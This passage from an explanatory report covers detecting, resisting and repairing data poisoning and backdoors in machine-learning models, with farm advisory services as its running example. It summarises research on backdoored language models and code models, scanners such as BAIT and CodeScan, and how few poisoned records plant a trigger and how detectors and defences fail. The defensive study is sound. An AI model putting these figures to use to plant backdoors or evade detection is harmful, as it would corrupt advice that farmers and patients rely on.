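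Le and colleagues tested the method on models that summarise computer code, using 252 combinations of settings and attacks. In two-thirds of the attack scenarios, the usual settings were not the best. In one scenario, the attack succeeded 100% of the time after a defence with the usual settings, but 4.29% of the time with the best ones. The share of poisoned records removed was also a poor predictor of how well the attack worked afterwards. One reason may be that the remaining records are enough for the attack to work. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, and that many would remain if an attacker planted 2,500 and the developer removed 90% of them.

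### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues' method uses the same internal features but sorts the records into groups. The developer trains a model on the suspect data, takes the last internal layer's output for each record, separates the records by label and compresses each output to a few numbers. A standard procedure called k-means then divides the records under each label into two groups, so that each record lies as close as possible to its group's centre. K-means produces two groups even when no records are poisoned, so the developer needs a way to decide whether either group is poisoned.

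One test compares the sizes of the groups. In the original experiments, clean records split into roughly equal halves, while poisoned records almost always formed a separate, smaller group. If 100 of 1,000 photos labelled "healthy" are poisoned, the split should be about 100 to 900 instead of 500 to 500.

Another test uses the silhouette score, which measures how clearly the two groups are separated. A record's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other records in its own group and b is its average distance to the records in the other group. Chen and colleagues suggest treating a label as suspicious if the average score of its records is above a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.

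In the test that needs the most computation, the developer trains a new model without the suspect group and then uses it to classify that group. Suppose the new model classifies 8 of the 100 suspect photos as "healthy" and 85 as "common rust". The ratio 8/85 is about 0.09, far below the suggested threshold of 1, so the developer concludes that somebody relabelled rusted leaves as healthy. Chen and colleagues also recommend averaging the images in each group, because a person can often see a shared sticker at once.

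The method worked very well in tests on handwritten digits, road signs and film reviews, but later work was less favourable. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that the groups overlap when the trigger is subtle. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), many clean sets of images had higher silhouette scores than sets containing backdoor images.

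*RPP* (2026) compares several detectors against ten backdoor attacks. Spectral signatures caught 93.1% of the poisoned records in the easiest case and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the clean ones. In the hardest case, they caught 12.1% and wrongly flagged 8.5%. At its best, activation clustering caught 97.8% and wrongly flagged 2.8%, and at its worst it caught 9.3% and wrongly flagged 26.7%. An operator doesn't know in advance which attack to expect, so a detector's best result is a poor guide to the protection it gives.

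The 2021 overview describes a simpler check for feature collision, the clean-label method that makes a parrot photo's features inside the model resemble a dog's. The developer finds the records whose internal features are closest to those of a suspect record. If most of these neighbours are dogs but the suspect record is labelled "parrot", the developer removes it.

### Tracing a bad prediction to its records

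The direct way to find which training records led a model to give bad advice is to remove one record, retrain the model and see whether the advice changes. The table shows the results of this test for the six nitrogen plots, where a kilogram of nitrogen had to add at least 0.006 tonnes of grain to pay for itself.

| Plot removed | New slope (tonnes per kg of nitrogen) | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | No nitrogen |
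| 0 kg, 4 t | −0.001 | No nitrogen |
| 50 kg, 5 t | 0.005 | No nitrogen |
| 100 kg, 6 t | 0.005 | No nitrogen |
| 150 kg, 7 t | 0.003 | No nitrogen |
| 200 kg, 8 t | −0.004 | No nitrogen |
| 200 kg, 2 t (false) | 0.020 | 200 kg/ha |

Only removing the false plot record changes the advice. The calculation shows which record the advice depends on, but not whether that record is false. The table would look the same if the crop on that plot really had failed, so the ministry would have to inspect the plot or repeat the trial to find out.

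The test can also miss poisoned records when there are several of them. With 50 true plots and ten copies of the false one, removing any single copy leaves the slope just under 0.006, so the advice doesn't change and no single record appears to be the cause. The investigator would have to remove suspicious records in groups, for example all those from one field officer.

Retraining a large model once for every record takes too long. In 2017, Koh and Liang proposed using influence functions to estimate the effect of removing a record without retraining. If the developer removes record z from a set of n, the loss on the bad prediction changes by approximately (1/n) · g(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z). Here g is the direction and rate at which the loss on one record changes as the parameters change, and H describes how sharply the average loss curves around the trained parameters. A large negative result means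 the model would do better on this case without z. For big models, H is too large to calculate exactly, so developers approximate it too.

Tracing starts from a visible error, so influence functions don't apply directly to backdoors, as Tran and colleagues note. But if an inspector happens to photograph a leaf with the coloured tag and notices the wrong diagnosis, tracing can start from that photo.

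### Testing the finished model

A trusted test set consists of records that the operator gathered and checked separately from the training data. It reveals untargeted poisoning but rarely a backdoor, because a backdoor can change accuracy on clean records very little. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), the backdoor changed accuracy on clean images of handwritten digits by at most 1.15 percentage points. On pictures of clothing, the largest loss was 3.3 points, in a model with 20% of its training data poisoned, and the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time.

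The same problem appears in medicine. Alber and colleagues added medical misinformation amounting to 0.001% of a language model's training text. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful answers became 4.8% more frequent, but the model's scores on standard language tests did not change.

An operator can report accuracy separately for each district, crop variety and season, which may reveal a targeted attack that does not show in the overall average. Each group needs enough test records for this to work. If an app is right on 90% of 50 test photos from one valley, chance alone can easily move that figure by eight points in either direction.

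The test records must also come from a different source than the training data. Le and colleagues tested their code models on poisoned records, scoring how closely the models' summaries matched human ones. The clean model scored 17.69, while models trained on data that was 10% poisoned scored about 26. A developer who sets aside part of a poisoned collection for testing could therefore choose the poisoned model because it scores higher.

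### Reconstructing a trigger

If a small sticker turns every photo into "healthy", a defender can search for that sticker without knowing what it looks like. For each label t, a program looks for a pattern p and a mask m, which marks the pixels to cover, that minimise

average of ℓ(f((1 − m)·x + m·p), t) + λ|m|

over a set of clean photos x. The first part is small when the model gives the label t to photos with the pattern on them, and the second part, weighted by λ, keeps the pattern small. Wang and colleagues popularised this approach in 2019 with a method called Neural Cleanse.

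Suppose an app has five labels, and the smallest patterns for four of them cover 55, 58, 60 and 64 pixels, while the pattern for "healthy" covers only 6. The median is 58 and the median distance from it is 3, so 6 is far below the normal range and the operator should suspect a backdoor. The three-label maize app described earlier has too few labels to show what is normal. The search can also find real features of a disease. A small rust-coloured spot may make the model label most photos "common rust" because rust looks like that, even if there was no attacker.

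Published success rates for such detectors often come from heavily poisoned models. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) attributes its unusually low detection rates to poisoning a much smaller share of the training data than earlier papers did. With the share raised to 10%, its improved detector found between 88% and 100% of the poisoned models, depending on the attack. *HalluProbe* (2026), a scanner for models that answer questions about images, also became more accurate as the poisoned share rose, up to about the share at which the backdoor itself worked reliably. That experiment counted only poisoned models, so it gives no false alarm rate.

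### Scanners for language models

Searching for a trigger works poorly on text because a program has to replace a word all at once, whereas it can adjust the colour of a pixel gradually. Nobody knows in advance what harmful answer to search for. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) also report, in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, that some poisoned models have no trigger to find. *ToxScreen* (2026), a test collection for such scanners, includes a kind of backdoor that responds to the subject of a conversation instead of a secret phrase. A farm chatbot with this fault might criticise one seed company whenever a conversation mentioned it.

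An earlier scanner, BAIT, searches for the harmful answer instead of the trigger. It adds a candidate first word to many ordinary questions and lets the model continue. With most first words, the continuations vary with the question, but if the word begins an answer that an attacker planted, the model tends to complete the same answer every time. BAIT scores each candidate answer by the probability the model assigns to each next word given the answer's preceding words, averaged over the questions. A high average suggests a backdoor.

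Yan and colleagues found that BAIT fails on models that write computer code. Ordinary code is repetitive, so harmless passages look planted, and two pieces of code can contain the same security flaw in different words. Their scanner, CodeScan, compares the structure of the code instead of its wording and has another language model check the recurring structures for a security flaw. In a test on 117 models, it was right more than 97% of the time, with an F1 score of about 0.98. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of real cases found.

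CodeScan needs no access to the model's parameters, but the defender must name the flaw to look for. A ministry could adapt the approach to a farm chatbot by listing dangerous answers, such as doses above the legal limit, and asking the chatbot many ordinary questions about each. This test would miss poisoning on subjects not on the list.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tests adapters, small add-ons that developers use to fine-tune a language model. The researchers put 21 different opening phrases in front of requests and counted how often the model misbehaved. The highest rate for any phrase was 2% in a clean adapter and in one trained with five poisoned examples, 28% with 15, 53% with 20 and 100% with 25 or 50. The 21 phrases included the real trigger, which an ordinary defender would not know. With 25 or more poisoned examples, several other phrases also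 set off the backdoor, so a defender might find it by guessing, though in tests by Souly and colleagues a phrase close to the trigger did not work. The adapter study included only one clean adapter, too few to measure false alarms.

### Checking answers against a graph of medical facts

Alber and colleagues looked for medical misinformation in the model's answers instead of its training records. They used a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as linked pairs, such as a drug and the disease it treats. A program extracts the medical claims from an answer, looks for each one in the graph, and flags those it can't find as possible misinformation.

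The review of clinical language models mentioned above gives the screen a precision of 81.3%, a recall of 91.9% and an F1 score of 85.7%. That precision and recall would give an F1 of 86.3%, so 81.3% may be a misprint for 80.3%, which fits the other two figures. With either precision, the screen found about nine in ten harmful answers, and about one in five of its alarms was wrong.

That proportion depends on how many harmful answers the test contained. If half the test answers were harmful, a precision of 80.3% means the screen flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. At that rate, in a service where only 1% of answers were harmful, fewer than one in 25 flagged answers would be harmful. The screen also can't distinguish a false claim from a true one that is too new for the graph. The official pesticide register, suggested earlier for checking a farm chatbot's doses, is smaller than a medical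 graph and easier to keep up to date.

### A 99% score on smart-farm devices

The best-sounding result on farms comes from a George Washington University thesis, *Detecting Data Poisoning Attacks on Smart Farm Devices Using Machine Learning* (Mickalson, 2025). Mickalson trained a neural network that reached 99% on accuracy, precision, recall and F1. The thesis also includes an autoencoder, compressed to run on small farm devices, that learns to reproduce normal data and flags whatever it reproduces badly.

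The data came from 23 files containing both numbers and categories, and the attacks were of four types with standard names in the study of computer break-ins: password, backdoor, injection and man-in-the-middle. In the University of Queensland's *NetFlow v3 Datasets*, which contain records of network traffic, a "backdoor" is an attack on a computer that accepts remote access, and "injection" means sending a program input that makes it do something unintended. In the university's *Machine Learning-Based NIDS Datasets*, "password" attacks guess or intercept passwords. A man-in-the-middle attack intercepts communication between two devices.

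If Mickalson's labels have these usual meanings, the network learned to recognise attacks on devices and their connections, not false records in a training set. That is useful because someone who breaks into a gateway can change the data passing through it. But the network would not have been trained to detect a farmer who wets the soil beside a probe or uploads a false label from a genuine account. The thesis is therefore weak evidence that anyone can find poisoned farm data 99% of the time.

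A detector's precision also depends on the share of records that are attacks. In one of the Queensland data sets, that share is 39%. A detector with 99% precision and recall on such a mix wrongly flags about 0.64% of normal records. In a collection of a million records with 250 poisoned ones, the same rates would produce about 6,400 false alarms, and fewer than 4% of alarms would be correct.

### Why most alarms can be false

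This is the base-rate problem. When the thing a detector looks for is rare, even a small rate of error on the many harmless records produces more alarms than the few harmful ones can. If p is the poisoned share, r the share of poisoned records that the detector catches and f the share of clean records that it wrongly flags, then

share of alarms that are right = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

In a data set of a million records, 250 of them poisoned, a detector that catches 99% of poisoned records and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones would flag about 248 poisoned records and 9,998 clean ones. Only 2.4% of the flagged records would be poisoned. The table also shows results using the activation clustering rates from the *RPP* comparison, and includes a small regional data set for contrast.

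| Records | Poisoned | Caught | Clean records wrongly flagged | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 250 | 99% | 1% | 248 | 9,998 | 2.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 250 | 97.8% (clustering, easiest attack) | 2.8% | 245 | 27,993 | 0.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 250 | 9.3% (clustering, hardest attack) | 26.7% | 23 | 266,933 | 0.01% |
| 200 | 20 | 99% | 1% | 20 | 2 | 92% |

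In the first case, an agronomist would need about 340 hours to check every alarm at two minutes each. For half of the alarms to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.025% of the clean records, one-fortieth of the assumed rate. The small data set is much easier to check because a tenth of it is poisoned, but 200 photos may be too few to train a reliable detector.

A second check on the flagged records helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it also catches 99% of poisoned records and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, about 245 poisoned records and 100 clean ones would remain flagged, so 71% of the flagged records would be poisoned. But the two checks often make the same mistakes, because both tend to misclassify the same unusual records.

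The calculation also applies to scanners for whole models. If a scanner correctly classifies 97% of both clean and poisoned models, and one in 1,000 models in a public library is poisoned, the scanner will raise about 30 false alarms for each poisoned model it finds.

### Droughts and new pests as false alarms

Most detectors look for records that are rare, unlike the others and similar to one another. Poisoned records often fit that description, but so do records from a drought. In the example with five photos, suppose the fifth shows a healthy leaf curled by drought. The photo's internal features would still be far from those of the other four, and its score would still be 16.

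Activation clustering can fail in the same way. If 100 of 1,000 photos labelled "healthy" come from drought-stressed fields, the method may separate them from the other 900. A new model trained without them has no examples of healthy leaves curled by drought and may classify most such leaves as diseased, as it might if someone had falsified the labels. Tran and colleagues tested a mixed label by combining cats and dogs into "pets" and adding poisoned pictures of cars. Spectral signatures still removed every poisoned car, but cars differ from cats and dogs far more than a diseased leaf differs from a dry one.

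Checking records against a reference source can also reject true ones. Marche and colleagues note that portable sensors can pick up short pollution episodes, such as an industrial release, that disappear in the averages from fixed stations. A rule that deletes any reading far from the station's average would delete the readings from such an episode. On a farm, every check that relies on earlier photos would flag the first photos of a new pest as wrong, including a review by an agronomist who has never seen the pest.

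Deleting such records can do serious harm even when they are a small share of the data. Suppose a province trains its yield model on 10,000 plots, 300 of which come from a drought year and yielded 2 tonnes per hectare instead of the usual 6. An outlier check that removes 270 of the drought plots discards only 2.7% of the data but 90% of the drought records. In the next dry season, the model may forecast close to the usual yield. If it forecast 6 tonnes per hectare on 100,000 hectares that went on to yield 2, the ministry would expect 600,000 tonnes and get 200,000, and it might discover the shortfall too late to arrange imports.

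The developer may not notice the mistake in testing. If the same check has also removed most drought plots from the test records, the model's measured accuracy may even improve. Operators should therefore keep unusual records in the test set once somebody has confirmed that they are genuine, and report the results for those records separately.

The pattern of the alarms can help to distinguish drought from poisoning. Drought alarms occur where rainfall was low and affect neighbouring farms whoever reports them, while poisoned records may share an account, a supplier or an upload date. This evidence is not conclusive, because one field officer may report a whole village's real losses. An operator can set the flagged records aside, group them by place and source, and send someone to a few farms in each group. Visiting five of 300 farms that report the same strange damage is affordable, and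 if a new pest caused the damage, the plant health service needs to know quickly.

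## Training methods that tolerate bad data, and repair after an attack

No check catches every false record without discarding many true ones, so developers also use training methods that limit the damage from the false records that remain. If a poisoned model is already in use, the operator has to repair or replace it.

### Trimmed regression

In trimmed regression, the developer fits a model, sets aside the records furthest from it and refits it to the rest. The developer then measures every record against the new model, including those set aside, and repeats the procedure until the selection stops changing. A record's residual is the gap between its recorded value and the model's prediction. The table gives the residuals in the nitrogen example, in tonnes per hectare, with one false record and with three identical false records.

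| Record | Residual with one false record | Residual with three false records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 kg, 4 t | −0.75 | −1.29 |
| 50 kg, 5 t | 0 | 0 |
| 100 kg, 6 t | 0.75 | 1.29 |
| 150 kg, 7 t | 1.50 | 2.57 |
| 200 kg, 8 t | 2.25 | 3.86 |
| 200 kg, 2 t (false) | −3.75 | −2.14 each |

With one false record, the largest residual belongs to that record, and dropping it restores the true slope of 0.02.

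Three false records tilt the line downwards, and the largest residual, 3.86, now belongs to the genuine plot with the highest yield. A developer who drops the three worst-fitting records loses that plot, the genuine 150 kg plot and only one of the false copies. The next round restores that false copy and drops the genuine 100 kg plot instead. The procedure stops there with a slope of about −0.013, so the model recommends no nitrogen.

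A developer could still find the true line by trying all 56 ways to choose five of the eight records, because only the five genuine plots lie exactly on one line. With hundreds of records, there are far too many combinations to try. False records that are consistent with each other pull the model towards them, and the genuine records then look like the outliers. Three accomplices, or one person with three accounts, can submit such records.

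Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues developed a form of trimming called TRIM in *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018). It starts from a random selection of records, so it can find the right line on one attempt and stop at a wrong one on another. They tested it on 1,400 records from each of three data sets, which covered house prices, loan interest rates and doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, with poisoning rates from 4% to 20%. In most tests, the average squared error was less than 1% above that of a model trained on clean data.

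They also proved a guarantee that holds if the method selects the best possible set of records. Let α be the number of false records divided by the number of true ones. On at least a share 1 − α of the true records, the resulting model's average squared error is at most 1 + α/(1 − α) times that of the clean model. At α = 0.2, the limit is 1.25 times the clean model's error. In the nitrogen example with three false records, α is 0.6, so the guarantee covers only two of the five true plots.

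The developer must also tell TRIM how many records to drop, a number nobody knows in practice. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, poisoned three data sets at a rate of 4% and ran TRIM with guesses from 0% to 10%. Guesses that were too low left poison in the data, guesses that were too high removed genuine records, and both increased the error. They proposed a version that searches for the right number and reported that it worked well on 26 data sets. In a yield model, a guess that is too high could remove genuine records from drought plots.

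Developers can also keep every record but limit its influence. In a least-squares fit, an error of 4 tonnes counts 16 times as much as an error of 1 tonne. Huber regression squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size. Müller and colleagues tested seven kinds of model on warfarin data from 59 contributors, who each supplied about 1.7% of it on average. After they added 2% poisoned records, the median of the seven models' average errors rose from 8.49 to 11.07, and about a fifth fewer patients would have received a dose within 20% of the right one. The Huber model's error rose only from 8.40 to 8.46.

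Jagielski and colleagues found the opposite. In their tests, Huber regression did far worse than TRIM, with errors up to about 1,300 times as large. The difference is probably due to the attacks. Müller and colleagues moved the dose in each poisoned record to the opposite extreme, which gave the record a large residual that Huber regression discounts. Jagielski and colleagues used up to ten times as much poison and designed some of it to resemble genuine records. A ministry could reasonably use Huber regression against a single dishonest contributor, but should not rely on it against an organised group.

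### Combining updates in federated learning

In federated learning, the server can trim only the parameter changes that farms send. Suppose five farms send changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and −10 for one parameter. Their average is −1.16, so the one false value reverses the direction of the change. The median, the middle value, is 1.0.

The trimmed mean removes a share β of the values at each end and averages the others. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) gives it as

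u = Σ(remaining values) / ((1 − 2β)m),

where m is the number of participants. ("Byzantine" is the researchers' word for participants who may behave in any way at all.) With β = 20%, the server drops −10 and 1.2 and averages the other three values, which gives 1.0. It repeats this for every parameter in the model.

Both methods assume that most participants are honest. If two of the five farms send −10, trimming 20% removes only one of the false values, and the average of 0.9, 1.0 and the remaining −10 is −2.7. *Federated Learning* (2021), an overview, states that β must be at least as large as the attackers' share. The median still gives 0.9 with two attackers but fails with three. The median also counts every farm equally however many photos it reports, so a farm can't gain weight by inflating its count. But an attacker can gain weight by registering fake farms, so the server still needs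 the identity checks described earlier.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) gives the error of the trimmed mean, apart from constant factors, as α/√n + 1/√(nm), where α is now the attackers' share of the participants, n is the number of records per participant and m is the number of participants. For 50 farms with 200 photos each and 10% attackers, the two terms are about 0.007 and 0.010. With 5,000 farms the second term falls to 0.001, but the first stays at 0.007. Recruiting more farms doesn't reduce the harm from attackers if their share stays the same. Collecting more photos per farm does reduce it.

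An attacker can send values at the edge of the honest range, such as 0.9 in the example, which the server can't tell from honest ones. The shift in each parameter is small, but a model may have millions of parameters. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), the unavoidable error of both methods can grow with the square root of the number of parameters. More complicated methods avoid this growth.

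Published tests confirm that trimming can fail. *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that defeated some statistical defences and corrupted a model for recognising handwritten digits when only 15% of participants were malicious. It also cites experiments in which attackers increased the shared model's error even though the server used robust methods to combine the updates.

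Robust averaging can also harm honest farms whose conditions are unusual. Suppose eight lowland farms send a change of 1.0 for some parameter, and two hill farms send −2 because their crops respond differently to water. The ordinary average is 0.4. The median and the 20% trimmed mean are both 1.0, so the hill farms have no influence on that parameter in the model they receive, just as two attackers sending −2 would have none.

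One answer is to sort similar participants into groups, train a separate model for each group and trim only within it. The hill farms would then set the values for their own model. But attackers can more easily make up a large share of a small group. If ten of 100 farms are dishonest, they are 10% of the scheme, but if all ten pose as hill farms and join 12 genuine ones, they are 45% of that group. The proof in *Byzantine-Robust Clustered Federated Learning* (2023) assumes this worst case, in which all the attackers target the smallest group.

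### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Trimming works only if the false records or updates look different from the true ones. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) avoids this assumption with a certified defence, a training method whose resistance to poisoning can be proved. The developer uses a hash of each record to divide the training set into, say, 100 parts, and trains a separate model on each part. All 100 models then vote on a leaf's diagnosis, and the most common answer is used.

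Adding or removing one record affects only one part, so it can change only one vote. If 70 models answer "common rust" and 30 answer "healthy", each changed vote narrows the gap by two, so the attacker needs 20 changes to reach a tie. Adding or removing fewer than 20 records therefore can't alter the answer, whatever those records contain. In general, the safe number of changes is half the gap between the two leading answers, rounded down, with a small allowance for how the system breaks ties. The operator can calculate it without knowing whether the data is poisoned. If the vote on the actual data is 70 to 30, a clean set that differed by fewer than 20 records would have given the same answer.

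An altered record can affect two models, because its new hash may move it to another part. In the example, the guarantee then covers fewer than ten altered records. The developer can avoid this by assigning records to parts according to something the attacker can't change. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), which extends the method to linked data, notes that the number of models one false item can affect depends on how the developer splits the data. If a farm app assigned all of a farm's photos to the same part, a 70 to 30 vote would withstand up to 19 dishonest farms, however many photos each one sent.

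According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the proof also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool models trained without poisoned data. But it only guarantees that the answer would not change. If 70 models misread a rare disease because there were too few photos of it, the proof protects that wrong answer just as well.

Levine and Feizi calculated how many changes at least half of the test images could withstand. The method in the last column does better because it protects only against false labels, so each model can learn from all the images without their labels and use only the labels from its own part of the data.

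| Data set | Images added or removed | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Over 500 | Over 600 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos, 10 labels) | 9 | Over 300 |
| German traffic signs (43 labels) | 20 | 176 |

The nine images for CIFAR-10 are 0.018% of its training set. Tran and colleagues planted 250 or 500 images in the same set for their detection tests, far more than the guarantee covers. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, raised the share of certified images by at most about five percentage points without losing accuracy.

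Splitting the data also makes the system less accurate, because each model learns from only a small part. On the handwritten digits, the label version with the guarantee above classified a little over 93% of clean images correctly, while ordinary models exceed 99%. The loss grows with the difficulty of the task and the number of parts. If a cooperative with 200 leaf photos trained 100 models, each would get two photos, which is too few to learn from. An app that works offline would have to run all 100 models on the farmer's phone.

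Splitting the training data into fewer parts may be enough, because the original proof assumes the worst case, in which a single false label can change a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many labels an attacker would have to change to flip each model's vote. If ten models vote 7 to 3, the original proof guarantees that one changed label is harmless, but no more, because two could produce a tie. If each of the seven models would need at least 30 changed labels to flip, a tie would take at least 60.

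On CIFAR-10, ten models with this calculation withstood up to 26.5% more changed labels than 1,000 models without it. The result applies only to label flipping. The calculation is exact for infinitely wide neural networks, a mathematical idealisation, so Mohgaonkar and colleagues used a looser method for ordinary networks. Regional farm data sets remain hard to protect in this way because ten models trained on only 20 photos each would still be weak.

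Some developers try to separate poisoned records from clean ones during training, because models usually learn a backdoor more easily than the ordinary task. Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, train a reference model to learn the backdoor and use it to identify the poisoned records. They report near-perfect removal with a negligible loss of accuracy in their own tests. The approach would not help against a false yield record like the one in the nitrogen example, which has no trigger to learn. It might also flag a large batch of nearly identical genuine photos, because these might be easy to learn too.

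### Going back to an earlier version

The fastest repair is rollback, in which the operator replaces the poisoned model with an earlier version. It takes minutes if the operator kept the old model and knows when the false data arrived. If someone began uploading false records in March 2025 and an inspector noticed in June 2026, the operator has to go back to a model trained on data up to February 2025. That model's training data doesn't include crop varieties or pests that arrived later. Rollback also can't remove the poison if it was in a downloaded model that the operator used as the base for every version.

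Retraining without the suspect records keeps the newer data. Retraining a straight-line yield model takes less than a second, but retraining a large language model may cost millions of dollars. A developer who uses the voting method needs to retrain only the models trained on parts of the data that contained suspect records.

Retraining works fully only if the developer has found all the poison. In the experiments in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), manipulated records made up 1% of the training set, and retraining failed to remove their effect even when the developer knew 80% of them. In a set of 50,000 photos, that is like removing 400 of 500 false photos and retraining with the other 100 still in the set. Souly and colleagues likewise found that a backdoor depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples. A developer who finds some false records from one source should therefore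 consider removing everything that source sent, including records that look fine.

### Fine-tuning on clean data

Developers can also try to remove the effect of false records by fine-tuning the poisoned model, which means continuing to train it on a small set of trusted records. *Fully Decentralized Certified Unlearning* (2025) includes a test of this on image models that many participants had trained together. Before the repair, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time. Fine-tuning reduced this to about 18%. The rate for a model retrained from scratch was about 10%, roughly what guessing among ten labels would give, so fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor's effect but not all of it. Two other methods in the same test left the backdoor working about 35% and 60% of the time.

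Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so only the supplier can repair a commercial chatbot this way. Fine-tuning on a small clean dataset can also remove useful abilities along with the effects of the poison. If the dataset contains no photos from hill farms, the repaired app may get worse at diagnosing crops grown there.

### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain records had never been in its training set, without retraining it from scratch. Researchers developed it largely to meet privacy laws that let people demand the deletion of their data. Many methods adjust the model's parameters so that it fits the unwanted records less well, in ways meant to preserve its performance on the rest.

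*Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reported a large recovery of accuracy after label flipping, even with up to half of the samples poisoned. *MUBox* (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods, found that their success varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack. One method worked with 2,500 falsely labelled images but could not preserve the model's accuracy with 5,000. Both studies assumed that the developer already knew which records were poisoned.

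*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024), the most thorough test, also made the generous assumption that every poisoned record is known. It tried eight leading methods on image and language models against attacks that included untargeted, targeted and backdoor poisoning. No method undid all the types of attack, even with a fairly large computing budget, and success also depended on the task. The paper concluded that the methods were not yet "ready for prime time" and offered limited benefit over retraining.

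They also devised a more sensitive test. They added faint random noise to some training images, kept a copy of the noise and then asked each method to unlearn those images. The noise hardly affects the model's accuracy, but training leaves a trace of it in the parameters. If unlearning had worked perfectly, the direction in which changing each image most affects the model's loss would be unrelated to its noise. Any remaining connection shows that the model still holds information from images it should have unlearned. The test needs only one training run, whereas some earlier tests required hundreds of extra models.

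Passing a backdoor test is weaker evidence that a method can remove the influence of poisoned data. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) points out that a backdoor's trigger is usually unrelated to the remaining data, so a method can remove it without disturbing anything else. False yield records for a real variety share soil, weather and satellite features with the true ones, so their influence is harder to remove, and a method that removes a backdoor may still fail on them.

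Most of these methods don't work if the developer knows only part of the poison. An exception is selective synaptic dampening, which weakens the parameters that matter much more to the known poison than to the other data. In the 2024 experiments on incomplete lists, it removed a simple backdoor when the developer knew only 10% of the poisoned records. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) improved the method and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. These results are for planted triggers, so they give little reason to expect similar success against false yields or misleading pesticide advice.

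Attackers can also exploit unlearning. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes users who submit records designed to make some unlearning methods very slow, then demand that those records be deleted. A farm service that promises to delete data on request could face large computing bills. Retraining is therefore usually safer for the small models common in agriculture. Unlearning is mainly worth considering as a temporary measure for models that are too expensive to retrain.

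### A response plan for a farm advisory service

An advisory service should withdraw advice that appears to be wrong before it knows the cause. If it has told farmers in one district to apply no nitrogen, and several agronomists report that this can't be right, the cause could be an attack, a broken sensor or a programming error, but the harm to farmers is the same. The service's plan should name a person who can withdraw advice at night or on a holiday, without proof of an attack.

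Withdrawal should cover all advice that depends on the same data. If data from the suspect plots also feeds the harvest forecast, the forecast has to stop too. The pest diagnosis tool can stay online because it was trained on separate photos, and switching it off during an outbreak would cause harm. Farmers still have to decide how much fertiliser to buy, so the app should show the last recommendation that agronomists checked, with its date, or an adviser's phone number.

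Before repairing the model, staff should copy it, along with the exact version of its training data, the training software, the change logs and the answers the service sent. Rollback and retraining can overwrite this material, and some systems delete old logs automatically. Staff should record a hash of each copy, note who made it and when, and keep one set offline. They should quarantine suspect records instead of deleting them, because investigators may need them and the developer will need them to test the repair. The copies may contain farmers' personal data, so only a few named people should have access.

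Copying must not delay the warning to farmers, so different people should do the two jobs. A farmer who applied no nitrogen may be able to correct the mistake while the crop is young, but not a month later. One who sprayed the wrong pesticide needs to know before selling the crop. The service can find these farmers only if it recorded who received which advice. The message should give the dates, the crops and districts affected, what to do now and whom to call. It should not mention an attack until there is evidence of one. Some farmers share phones or rarely open the app, so the service should also use radio, cooperatives and field officers. It should also warn other organisations that use the same data or model.

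The developer can then trace the wrong advice back to its training records with a method such as *Delta-Influence* (2024). Since a real drought can look like poisoning, someone should visit a few of the plots before the service removes their records or accuses anybody. Meanwhile, the service can run an earlier version of the model if agronomists check its advice first.

The repaired model should give sensible advice in the cases that raised the alarm and do well on the trusted test set in every district. If the attack used a trigger, the developer should also test the model with that trigger. The service has to close the route by which the false data arrived, or next season's training may bring the problem back. It can then reopen in one district, with agronomists reviewing a sample of the answers for several weeks. It can also tell everyone who received the warning what has changed.

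Staff should rehearse the plan, including the rollback, before each growing season. An old model may no longer run after updates to the software around it, and a winter rehearsal would reveal this before farmers start buying fertiliser.

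## Crimes and civil claims that apply to people who poison data

Anyone who poisons training data risks criminal prosecution, a civil claim from anyone they harm, or both. Legislators wrote nearly all of the relevant laws with break-ins, viruses and fraud in mind, so a court would have to decide whether they also cover a false leaf photo or yield record. Most published analysis of that question concerns the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, which dates from the 1980s.

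### The main US offence

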